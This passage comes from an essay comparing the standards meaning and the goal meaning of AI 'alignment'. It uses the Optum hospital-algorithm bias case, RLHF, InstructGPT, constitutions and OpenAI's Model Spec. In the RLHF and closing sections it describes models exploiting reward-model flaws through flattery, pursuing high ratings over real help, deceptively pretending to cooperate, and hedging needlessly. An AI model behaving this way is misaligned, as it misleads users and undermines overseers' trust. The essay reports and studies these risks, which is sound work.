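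Like "alignment", the term "common good principle" changed its meaning between chapters. Bostrom used it as the name of his rule. The values committee also recommended a "common good principle", but meant an idea from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, which designers could use when groups of stakeholders ranked their values differently.

### The Asilomar principles

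In January 2017, a month after IEEE published its draft, the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. Under the tenth, "Value Alignment", highly autonomous systems should be designed so that both their goals and their behaviour can be assured to align with human values for as long as they operate.

Catastrophic-risk researchers could see their concern in the principle's word "goals", and standards writers could see theirs in its requirement for assurance. The principle does not specify whose values count or what qualifies as assurance, so people could support the same phrase while meaning different things by it.

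Other Asilomar principles closely resemble IEEE's text. The eleventh calls for AI compatible with ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, the same four things IEEE's general principles committee had named in its first principle. The last is nearly the same as Bostrom's rule about superintelligence, which IEEE's superintelligence committee had quoted. Mallah worked for the institute while he was a chair of that committee, so the drafts could have influenced each other through him or other shared members. They could also have drawn on the same earlier sources.

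The Asilomar principles put value alignment, human rights and the common good under separate headings, so "alignment" did not have to cover everything that a good AI system should be. IEEE had put the word in the title of its document, so it had to cover privacy, weapons, employment and law as well.

### A glossary without "alignment"

By 2016 IEEE had a "Lexonomy" committee to find places where its committees shared the same intent and values but used different terms. They had the reverse problem with "alignment," which they used to mean different things.

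Jordan, Day and Ingram (2017) then compiled the initiative's glossary, *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, to make the language of IEEE's groups "consistent and aligned". They invited the chairs of the committees and standards working groups to nominate terms, and added more themselves. They then searched journals from 1970 to 2017 for definitions that were often cited or especially broad. Each entry has separate columns for ordinary language, computing, engineering, government and social science, and philosophy.

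The glossary has no entry for "alignment" or "value alignment", though it has entries for "art" and "triple bottom line". Its entry for "control", the word Bostrom had used for the central problem of superintelligence, includes industrial adaptive controllers and workplace fume hoods.

In the entry for "values", the columns for computing and engineering contain only an invitation to send in suggestions, ten months after a committee had told engineers to identify people's values and build them into machines. In the philosophy column, Jordan and colleagues quote a distinction from 1956, that one person can hold a value but only a group can have a norm. This fits the values committee's decision to work with the norms of communities.

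Nobody recorded why "alignment" was missing. The compilers left blanks in many entries and asked readers to fill them, so the lack of a settled definition would not have kept it out. Perhaps no chair nominated it, or everyone thought the word was too ordinary to need explaining. The compilers used it as an ordinary word when they described their own aims.

The initiative did change other terms. In version 2, which IEEE released in December 2017, it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "autonomous and intelligent systems" as its general term. According to a note reproduced in Explore AI Ethics (2017), it preferred the new term because it covered robotics, machine learning and other fields. The superintelligence committee kept "artificial" in its name.

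The mission statement also changed. In 2016 the aim was to educate every "technologist", meaning anyone involved in the research, design, manufacture or messaging around these systems. The executive summary of version 2 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* replaced "technologist" with "stakeholder" but kept almost the same definition. The new word was probably meant to include governments, which the definition now mentions. But the definition excludes a patient in the care home, who would be a stakeholder in value-sensitive design, because she has no part in making or promoting the robot. "Stakeholder" is a basic term in the standards community, and this definition of it left out most of the people the guidance was supposed to protect.

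### Public comments on version 2

Version 2 was longer, had more contributors, and kept the superintelligence chapter. Delft Design for Values' *Designing for Well-Being and Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2017) counted more than 100 recommendations in it and called it "crowd-sourced". The Delft institute's director, Virginia Dignum, had been on the values committee since version 1.

IEEE asked the public for comments and posted them as received in *EADv2 Feedback*. The contributors included Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and 16 groups of engineering students from the University of Virginia. None listed MIRI or the Future of Life Institute as their organisation, but people from both were already on the committees and had no need to write in.

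Some comments were about what should be aligned, although the commenters did not put it that way. Emil Vlad, an engineer, thought that suppliers should make systems as ethically neutral as possible and let users load their own values as settings. He compared such systems to a knife, which can do good or harm depending entirely on who holds it. Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources, doubted whether anyone should add norms to machines at all. She preferred to make sure that every member of a design team thought about the consequences of the work.

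Vlad's proposal is close to the superintelligence committee's idea of serving the operator, but he assumed that a machine would follow its settings. That committee had written a chapter about why a capable machine might not. The values committee would have objected that the people a machine affects are often not the ones who choose its settings. Rivoire's suggestion is about the design process, and IEEE's executive summary had called that alignment too.

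Ross Nippoldt, who tested software for Thomson Reuters, was more concerned with proof. He thought self-regulation had failed in banking, car manufacturing and many other industries, and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased checks by third parties. The committees on values and design methods had already recommended such checks in 2016, and the design methods committee had proposed an international body to monitor whether products met ethical criteria.

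### The chapter left out in 2019

IEEE published the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019 with 11 chapters, none of them on superintelligence. According to the acknowledgements, IEEE could not include the work of three committees "for timing reasons". Those committees had written about superintelligence, autonomous weapons and extended reality (technologies such as virtual reality).

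A slow review is the simplest explanation for the omission of the three chapters. IEEE said that they had yet to complete their review and that, once it had accepted them, they could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or in another publication. It did not say in the acknowledgements why they took longer than the rest. The document contains no sign of a quarrel over superintelligence. IEEE thanked Bourgon and Mallah for their leadership and still listed them as the committee's chairs, and Mallah was still on the initiative's executive committee. A dispute about superintelligence would probably not have removed a chapter on virtual reality as well.

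Whatever the reason for the omission, readers could still find the chapter about community norms but not the one about aligning a system with its operators. In the introduction and executive summary, IEEE wrote of systems "aligned with society's defined values and ethical principles" and of technology that "provably aligns with" society's well-being.

The summary of the values chapter also used more cautious language about machines as agents. In 2016 the committee had called machines that enter human communities "autonomous agents". The 2019 summary calls them "quasi-autonomous", and the introduction refers to "so-called 'Artificial Intelligence'". The superintelligence committee's argument had depended on machines that pursue their own objectives, sometimes against the people who run them. An engineer who first met "aligned" in the opening pages of the First Edition would have taken it to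 mean agreement with society's values, and would have had little reason to suspect that other researchers used it to describe a machine's goals.

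## One hospital algorithm judged under both meanings

In October 2019, the same year IEEE published its First Edition, four researchers reported racial bias in an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The case is useful for comparing the two meanings because the evidence is unusually good. Companies rarely let outsiders study such products, but these researchers had the algorithm's inputs, objective and predictions, as well as patients' medical records.

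### What the researchers found

The algorithm helped select patients for a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It assigned each patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider anyone above the 55th.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues used records from 2013 to 2015 to compare 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients and see whether those with the same score were equally sick. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

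The algorithm used insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but the costs it predicted already reflected the difference between the groups.

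The researchers estimated the bias's effect on selection by simulating a ranking without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures, which news reports repeated correctly, describe the makeup of the selected group and are easy to confuse with the proportion of Black patients who are selected, which is much lower. The selected group is the top 3% of the sample, or about 3,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient observed for one year), so the simulation would raise the proportion of Black patients selected from roughly 4% to 12%.

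The 46.5% also doesn't forecast what a repaired algorithm would do, because the simulation used patients' race and their actual illnesses, and a working program would have to predict the illnesses. *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of undated slides by Mullainathan, one of the researchers, gives 36.1% for what looks like the same simulation, so the result may depend on details of the method. An experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues is a better guide. They trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, to predict different outcomes. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

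| What the model predicts | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group still accounted for most of the spending captured by the cost model.

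### What has happened since

Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) identified the developer as Optum, a health-services company. Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores under the original version, and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%. The researchers hoped that Optum would release an improved product, but whether it did is unclear.

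Optum also told Nature that the researchers' conclusion was "misleading", because hospitals were meant to combine the score with other information, especially the doctor's expertise. The researchers had tested whether doctors corrected the bias in this way. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have made that 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the bias.

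New York's regulators told Optum's parent company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Milliman, a competitor, applied the study's definition to two of its own models in 2020 and reported finding no bias, though it had an interest in that result.

A 2024 federal rule bans discrimination through such tools. According to Fierce Healthcare, it requires hospitals and insurers to take steps to find out whether their algorithms use information such as race, sex or age. Those steps would identify Optum's algorithm because it used age and sex, but its list of inputs would not reveal its racial bias. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have abandoned tools that use race.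 Abandoning those tools addresses a different fault, since Optum's algorithm never used race.

### Two reviews of the same fault

Suppose a standards reviewer and a goal-sense researcher examine the original algorithm separately.

Following IEEE 7000, the standards reviewer starts with the design records, checking whom the developers consulted, what values those people named and what requirements resulted. Published accounts of the case mention no consultation with patients and no requirement that equally sick patients receive equal scores. If Optum has no record of either, the reviewer treats that as the fault. She asks the company to consult patients, write the requirement, set a threshold for it and keep checking after release.

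Changing what the algorithm predicts might not satisfy her. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) points out that designers may measure wellbeing by disease and hospital stays, while people in deprived areas may think of it more as reliable food and freedom from stress. A count of chronic conditions would then be another measure the developers had chosen for the patients. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) starts from the Optum case and recommends that developers work with the people an algorithm is likely to affect.

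A researcher who uses "aligned" in the goal sense starts with the algorithm's objective. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the algorithm was trained to predict cost. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) describe this mistake in the title of their paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. Hubinger and colleagues would call it a failure of outer alignment. The researcher recommends a better objective and wants evidence that patients with greater needs get higher scores, including at hospitals that supplied no training data, and minutes of a consultation would provide little of that evidence.

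He could use a test from *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before release. The test subtracts a group's average clinical need from its average predicted score, with both on the same scale. If a group averaged 0.55 for need and 0.40 for its score, the gap would be −0.15, with the negative sign meaning that the model underestimated the group's needs.

The remedy depends on what the operator wants. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) recommends predicting something other than cost if health need matters most, but adding fairness to the training objective if the developer mainly cares about cost. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) reanalysed the Optum case and found that a new algorithm could reduce the disparity without predicting health less accurately. It could not establish the same when accuracy meant predicting cost. A hospital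 that wanted only to forecast its spending might therefore have to give up some accuracy to be fair. The standards reviewer would still insist on fairness, but the goal-sense researcher would see nothing wrong with the objective.

Some hospitals have no good measure of need to train a model on. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) found that a model trained on cost can become fairer and more accurate about need if its developers leave out some information. Extra information helps the model predict cost, including the part that reflects unequal access to care.

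Writers on alignment have included this kind of problem in their field. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) wrote in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that problems of fairness and bias "are fundamentally alignment problems". Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) cited the Optum study in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* as one example of "social value misalignment", in which a technology conflicts with fairness or with what society wants from it.

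### What each meaning selects

"What people want" can refer to several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), DeepMind researcher Gabriel distinguished six possible targets for an AI system and gave objections to each. He did not discuss the hospital case, but the list applies to it easily.

| Target | What the hospital's algorithm would do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
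| Instructions | Predict cost, as its training specifies | A literal instruction can miss what the person meant |
| Expressed intentions | Find the patients with the greatest needs, as managers meant | Intentions can be misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Follow the preferences that people's behaviour suggests | People choose things that harm them or others, and deprived people may learn to expect little |
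| Informed preferences | Do what managers would want if they were rational and knew about the bias | Well-informed people can still want harmful things |
| Interests | Do what is best for patients | Patients' interests conflict, and someone has to decide between them |
| Values | Select patients as the hospital or society believes it morally should | People disagree about what is right and who should decide |

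The original algorithm followed its instructions but did not fulfill the intention behind them, which was to find the neediest patients. Aiming for revealed preferences, the wants inferred from people's behavior, could have repeated the mistake. Black patients in the study were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94. A system that inferred preferences from those visits would rate Black patients as wanting less routine care. Yet they also made almost twice as many emergency visits, which suggests that they needed more routine care.

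In the goal sense, the target of alignment depends on the definition. In Christiano's intent alignment, it is the operator's intentions. Russell and his colleagues chose preferences revealed by behaviour. Definitions that refer to people in general can extend to informed preferences or values.

In the standards sense, an aligned system should match the values of everyone it affects, and the team considers those people's interests when it asks about benefits and harms. This sense also requires proof, which Gabriel's list does not, because all six of its targets describe only what a system should match.

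Gabriel favoured values as the target for alignment, partly because moral principles can combine the other targets, for instance by letting people direct a system unless it would harm someone else. He thought the main difficulty was finding a fair way to choose principles when people disagree. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to apply. A standards reviewer would have the same problem, because she cannot check whether an algorithm does "what it morally ought to do" until someone turns that into a requirement.

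### Four invented versions

The following four hospitals are imaginary. Each uses an algorithm to choose patients for the same kind of programme.

The first hospital's algorithm is aligned in both senses. The hospital consults patients, nurses and doctors, who agree that the sickest people should come first. It writes a requirement that Black and White patients with the same score be equally sick, and trains the algorithm to predict illness. The scores reflect patients' needs there and at every clinic that later adopts the algorithm.

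The second hospital's algorithm is aligned only in the standards sense. The hospital follows the same process, and the algorithm passes every test, but it has learned to count blood tests instead of chronic conditions. Patients at this hospital have two blood tests a year for each condition, so half the number of blood tests always equals the number of conditions. A rural clinic then adopts the algorithm. A patient there has five conditions but only four blood tests a year, so the algorithm ranks him as if he had two conditions.

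The third hospital's algorithm is aligned only in the goal sense. The hospital's owner wants the extra nurses to go to the patients who bring in the most money, however healthy they are, and nobody consults the patients. The algorithm learns exactly what the owner wants and continues to do it at every new clinic.

**Aligned in neither sense.** The fourth hospital wants to help the sickest patients, consults nobody and trains its algorithm to predict total cost.

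| | Aligned in the goal sense | Not aligned in the goal sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned in the standards sense** | Patients agree that the sickest come first, and the scores follow need everywhere | The process and tests are good, but the algorithm has learned to count blood tests |
| **Not aligned in the standards sense** | The algorithm faithfully serves an owner who wants only revenue | The hospital wants to help the sickest, but the algorithm predicts cost |

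The "goal" of a risk score here means only the quantity that the score follows, since a score is not an agent with plans. The table's classification of the second hospital's algorithm applies only while the evidence supports it. Once monitoring at the rural clinic reveals the error, nobody can show that the algorithm respects patients' values there, and it is no longer aligned in either sense.

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the real algorithm's stated goal as finding the patients with the greatest needs. If that was its purpose, it belongs with the fourth hospital. But according to *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, Optum said the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". If a hospital had wanted only a forecast of spending, the same algorithm with the same scores would be aligned with that hospital in the goal sense.

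A hospital that wanted the programme to save money should look for patients with high avoidable costs, because such programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies. In the researchers' experiment, patients selected by the model trained to predict total costs accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, while those selected by the model trained to predict avoidable costs accounted for 21.5%. Total cost was therefore a slightly worse objective than avoidable cost, even for saving money.

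### Whether either meaning implies the other

The second and third hospitals show that neither meaning implies the other, at least when the goal sense refers to the operator's goals. If it refers to the goals of people generally, the third hospital's algorithm is not aligned in the goal sense, because most people would not want nurses sent to the most profitable patients. Even then, an algorithm could be aligned in the goal sense but not in the standards sense, because an engineer working alone might guess correctly what patients want and build an algorithm that pursues it without consulting anyone or keeping evidence.

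A hospital cannot test an algorithm in every future clinic, so it cannot prove that the algorithm will respect people's values in all conditions. Requiring that proof would be another way to try to close the gap between the two meanings, and the algorithm that counted blood tests would then fail from the start.

Comparing the algorithm's predictions between groups would have helped both reviewers with the real case. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped developers would run basic audits of this kind before a product reached real patients. The comparison has to use illness, because the algorithm would have passed an audit that compared only predicted and actual costs.

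## How language-model training mixed the two meanings

The makers of the hospital algorithm could write down its objective, but nobody can specify what makes a good answer to every request a person might type. AI companies therefore trained their language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. They called this alignment, and by 2022 they were describing products as "aligned".

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from a huge amount of internet text, and it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it replied with more story assignments. That is a reasonable prediction, since a page with one writing exercise often has several, but it is useless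 to someone who wants a story. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), calls the objective of predicting text "misaligned" with the aim of following instructions helpfully and safely.

### From ranked answers to a training objective

To fix this, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback.

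The raters first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the raters.

Next, the raters ranked between four and nine answers that models had written to the same prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so four answers made 6 comparisons and nine made 36. It then trained a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer. For one pair, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is

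loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(other answer))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 1. It is predicting a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first, and the loss is 0.31. If it had the scores the wrong way round, the chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, so the reward model learns which answers raters like better, and not whether they thought any of the answers good.

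In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts from customers. The reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person rated these answers, so the language model could learn to exploit any flaw in the reward model. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting from the model that had imitated the raters:

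adjusted reward = *r* − β log(*p*(new) / *p*(original))

Here *p*(new) and *p*(original) are the probabilities that the new and original models give that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model overrates flattery, scoring a flattering answer 3 and a plain one 2. The new model gives each answer half the time, while the original gave the flattering one 1% of the time and the plain one 40%. If β is 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 1.04 for the flattering answer and 1.89 for the plain one, so training favours the plain one. If β is 0.1, they are 2.61 and 1.98, so training favours the flattering one.

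### A step towards the goal sense

Researchers worried about catastrophe helped develop this method. Paul Christiano, who later defined intent alignment, was first author of a 2017 paper on using human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. He went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to AXRP.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had done this work. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to train it towards actions that people rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties, because people may be unable to judge the consequences of a capable system's actions, and a system that had only pretended to cooperate might act against them too fast for anyone to correct it. But he thought researchers would make little progress on those problems until somebody had built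 the basic version.

Christiano was also an author of Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper, which describes RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. They acknowledged that their work on current models did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

### "Helpful, honest, and harmless"

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, called an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". This definition covered both communities' concerns.

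Helpfulness, making a clear attempt to do what the user asks, is close to the goal sense. Harmlessness includes refusing to help build a bomb and not being offensive or discriminatory, a problem fairness researchers had studied for years. Honesty includes being accurate about the world and, ideally, about the AI's own internal state, which matters a great deal to anyone who fears a deceptive system.

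Askell and colleagues addressed two kinds of sceptic. Some thought alignment was speculative and distracted from the problems of existing AI. The researchers replied that a model with these three qualities would do less harm to society now. Others thought that aligning extremely capable systems would be a different kind of problem. The researchers shared that concern, but thought the best place to start was aligning models at the current level of ability.

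The paper acknowledges that all three criteria are partly subjective and often conflict, and that ideas of harm vary between people and cultures. It says that whoever deploys an AI has to take responsibility for how alignment is defined and how far the AI achieves it. A standards writer would agree, but would also want a procedure for choosing the definition, whereas the paper's introduction gives only the company's own choice.

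### What InstructGPT improved

The turning point came on 27 January 2022, when OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that its InstructGPT models, trained with RLHF, were now the default on the service other companies use to access its models. OpenAI said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

Its best-known result was that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model won although GPT-3 was about 135 times its size. The other results were more mixed:

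| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference, both models with 175 billion parameters | Raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time | 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers |
| Made-up facts in tasks such as summarising | 21%, against 41% for GPT-3 | Covers only tasks where the answer should stay within a supplied text |
| TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods | Truthful and informative answers about twice as often | The 1.3-billion model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size |
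| Toxic language | About 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked for respect | No advantage without that request, and more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic |
| Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of social bias | No significant improvement | More biased by this measure when the prompt asked for respect |

The bias tests use pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a person's gender. An unbiased model should assign both sentences the same probability, which gives the maximum score of 1 bit of entropy. A model that splits its probability 80 to 20 scores 0.72. A strong preference for either sentence counts as bias, even if it goes against a stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues thought that asking InstructGPT to be respectful might have made it more certain of its answers. The tests therefore do not prove that the model treated anyone unfairly, but they provide no evidence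 that training made it fairer.

Judging by raters' assessments of its answers, InstructGPT was better aligned than GPT-3 in the goal sense. It was not clearly better in the standards sense, because it had improved on some values but not on fairness.

Ouyang and colleagues blurred this difference by defining alignment as acting in accordance with the user's intention, and then counting being truthful, unbiased and harmless among the user's implicit intentions. Many users do want this, but someone who asks for a racist joke does not want an unbiased, harmless answer. InstructGPT followed most instructions even when the result could do harm. The researchers called this perhaps its greatest limitation, but it would count as a success under Christiano's definition, with the user as operator.

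Part of the cause was the instructions given to raters. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that OpenAI's researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers used a different ranking in training because teaching the model when to refuse involved difficult decisions that they left for later.

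### "Who are we aligning to?"

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, has a section titled "Who are we aligning to?" The model was trained on the preferences of a much narrower group than the phrase "human values" suggests. The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged a given comparison. OpenAI's researchers also influenced the ratings by writing the instructions and settling hard cases in a chat room.

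Customers wrote most of the prompts. OpenAI had admitted most of these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the company's networks. Raters had to guess what these customers wanted without seeing how they would use the answers. The customers' interests could also differ from their users' interests. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its website for as long as possible.

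OpenAI tested whether the results depended on these raters. A second group, whose ratings it had not used in training, preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the first. In another test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by other raters. But both groups came from the same recruitment firms, so the tests show little about the wider public.

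Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that researchers, raters or customers were the right source of preferences. They counted the broader population among the stakeholders, and thought it impossible to align a system with everyone's preferences at once. They suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. They also suggested training models that different groups could adjust to their own values, but noted that such models might still affect everyone else.

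IEEE 7000 would have a company record much of this, including who took part, how far they disagreed and whom the process left out. Under the standard, though, the team identifies the affected people before it sets the requirements, while OpenAI trained the model first and then described whom it had left out.

### Alignment as a selling point

RLHF for the largest InstructGPT model also took less than 2% of the computation used in GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. Mixing some ordinary text back into the training removed most of the "alignment tax", the loss of performance on other tasks.

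Anthropic came to a similar view. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF improved large models on almost all of their tests. They thought aligned models would probably be "more user-friendly and deployable", and saw little reason to release any other kind. They did not define "helpful" or "harmless", and mostly let raters interpret the words as they saw fit. The training made the model speak more positively about every racial and religious group they tested, but did not remove bias.

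For a company, "aligned" now meant something like "ready to sell". The trade press picked up the usage within weeks, when InfoQ (2022) called InstructGPT "better aligned with human intention". By November 2026, Anthropic's product page *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) included "Safety and alignment" as a standard heading, along with coding and availability.

### Written constitutions

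Raters choose between answers without stating the values behind their choices. In December 2022, Anthropic researchers proposed training a model on a written list of principles, which they called a constitution. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness in RLHF.

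In 2023 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that drew partly on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. An outsider could read the principles and object to one, which nobody can do with thousands of separate rankings. But Anthropic still chose the principles, and a model can follow a text in training without adopting the values in it.

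### Superalignment

OpenAI returned to the catastrophic-risk usage in July 2023, when it created a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to find out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI reasoned that RLHF depends on human supervision, and that people cannot reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are. In its announcement, OpenAI treated bias, discrimination and misuse as separate work.

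In one experiment, the team used a model about as capable as the 2019 model GPT-2 to supervise the much stronger GPT-4. The small model stood in for people and GPT-4 for a superintelligence. On language tasks, GPT-4 often did much better than its supervisor, though not as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. It did less well at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the basis of RLHF.

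OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike left the company. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, makes a similar division. Under "alignment risks", it gives Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm, which the company had raised from very low to low. It puts bias under "safeguards and harmlessness", although in 2021 Anthropic's researchers had made harmlessness one of the three parts of their definition of "aligned".

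### OpenAI's Model Spec

Since 2024, OpenAI has published its own description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. Its core is a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products with the model, and from users. OpenAI sets some rules that nobody can override, such as a ban on helping to make a bomb, but developers and users can change most of the others.

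OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If someone asks for help with a tobacco company's business plan, for example, the model should write the plan without demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI argues that otherwise the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

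On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first; the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the revision as part of its work on "value alignment", and calls faithfulness the foundation. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

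Faithfulness to intent is a new form of the goal sense of alignment. Care is much closer to what IEEE's values committee wanted in 2016, which was a machine that follows the norms of the community around it. Suppose a landlord asks the model for a letter that will persuade a tenant to leave. Faithfulness is a reason to write a persuasive letter, honesty means not inventing a legal right, and care means giving some weight to the tenant's situation. But the tenant has no place in the chain of command, and depends on the rules OpenAI wrote and on how the model applies them.

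The practical change may be small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions line by line and found the hierarchy of instructions basically the same. He noted that controlling side effects had moved from the highest level of authority to a level that users can override, though according to an AI he consulted, this made no practical difference. He also contrasted the Model Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's current constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue more. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about cases where the values conflict.

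Before this revision, OpenAI had tested its models against the Model Spec and reported compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. It interpreted the scores as evidence of "genuine and broad improvements in model alignment". Here "alignment" means that a model's behaviour matches a document its developer wrote. Outsiders can check this more easily than they can check a model's goals, but the value of a high score depends on the quality of the document.

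### Approval, legitimate values and trustworthy goals

Someone using "aligned" in the standards sense would object that a rater's approval does not make a value legitimate. The raters work for the company and follow its instructions, and nobody chose them to represent the people a model affects. If 73 raters prefer one answer and 27 prefer another, the reward model learns to favour the majority's answer even if that answer would hurt the other 27.

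The companies have responded by publishing their rules and asking for comments. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to draft an experimental constitution with about 1,000 Americans. OpenAI says it has changed the Model Spec many times in response to public feedback, and it invited people to say where they disagreed with the new version. These steps answer the charge of secrecy better than the charge of illegitimacy, because the public can only comment on OpenAI's rules, while staff from across the company approve the final text. In an IEEE working group, outsiders with an interest in the subject can vote on the draft.

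Catastrophic-risk researchers object that raters' approval is weak evidence of a model's goals. A model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is to get high ratings will give the same answers whenever raters can tell good answers from bad. InstructGPT showed a harmless version of the problem. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it had learned to hedge because they had told raters to reward humility.

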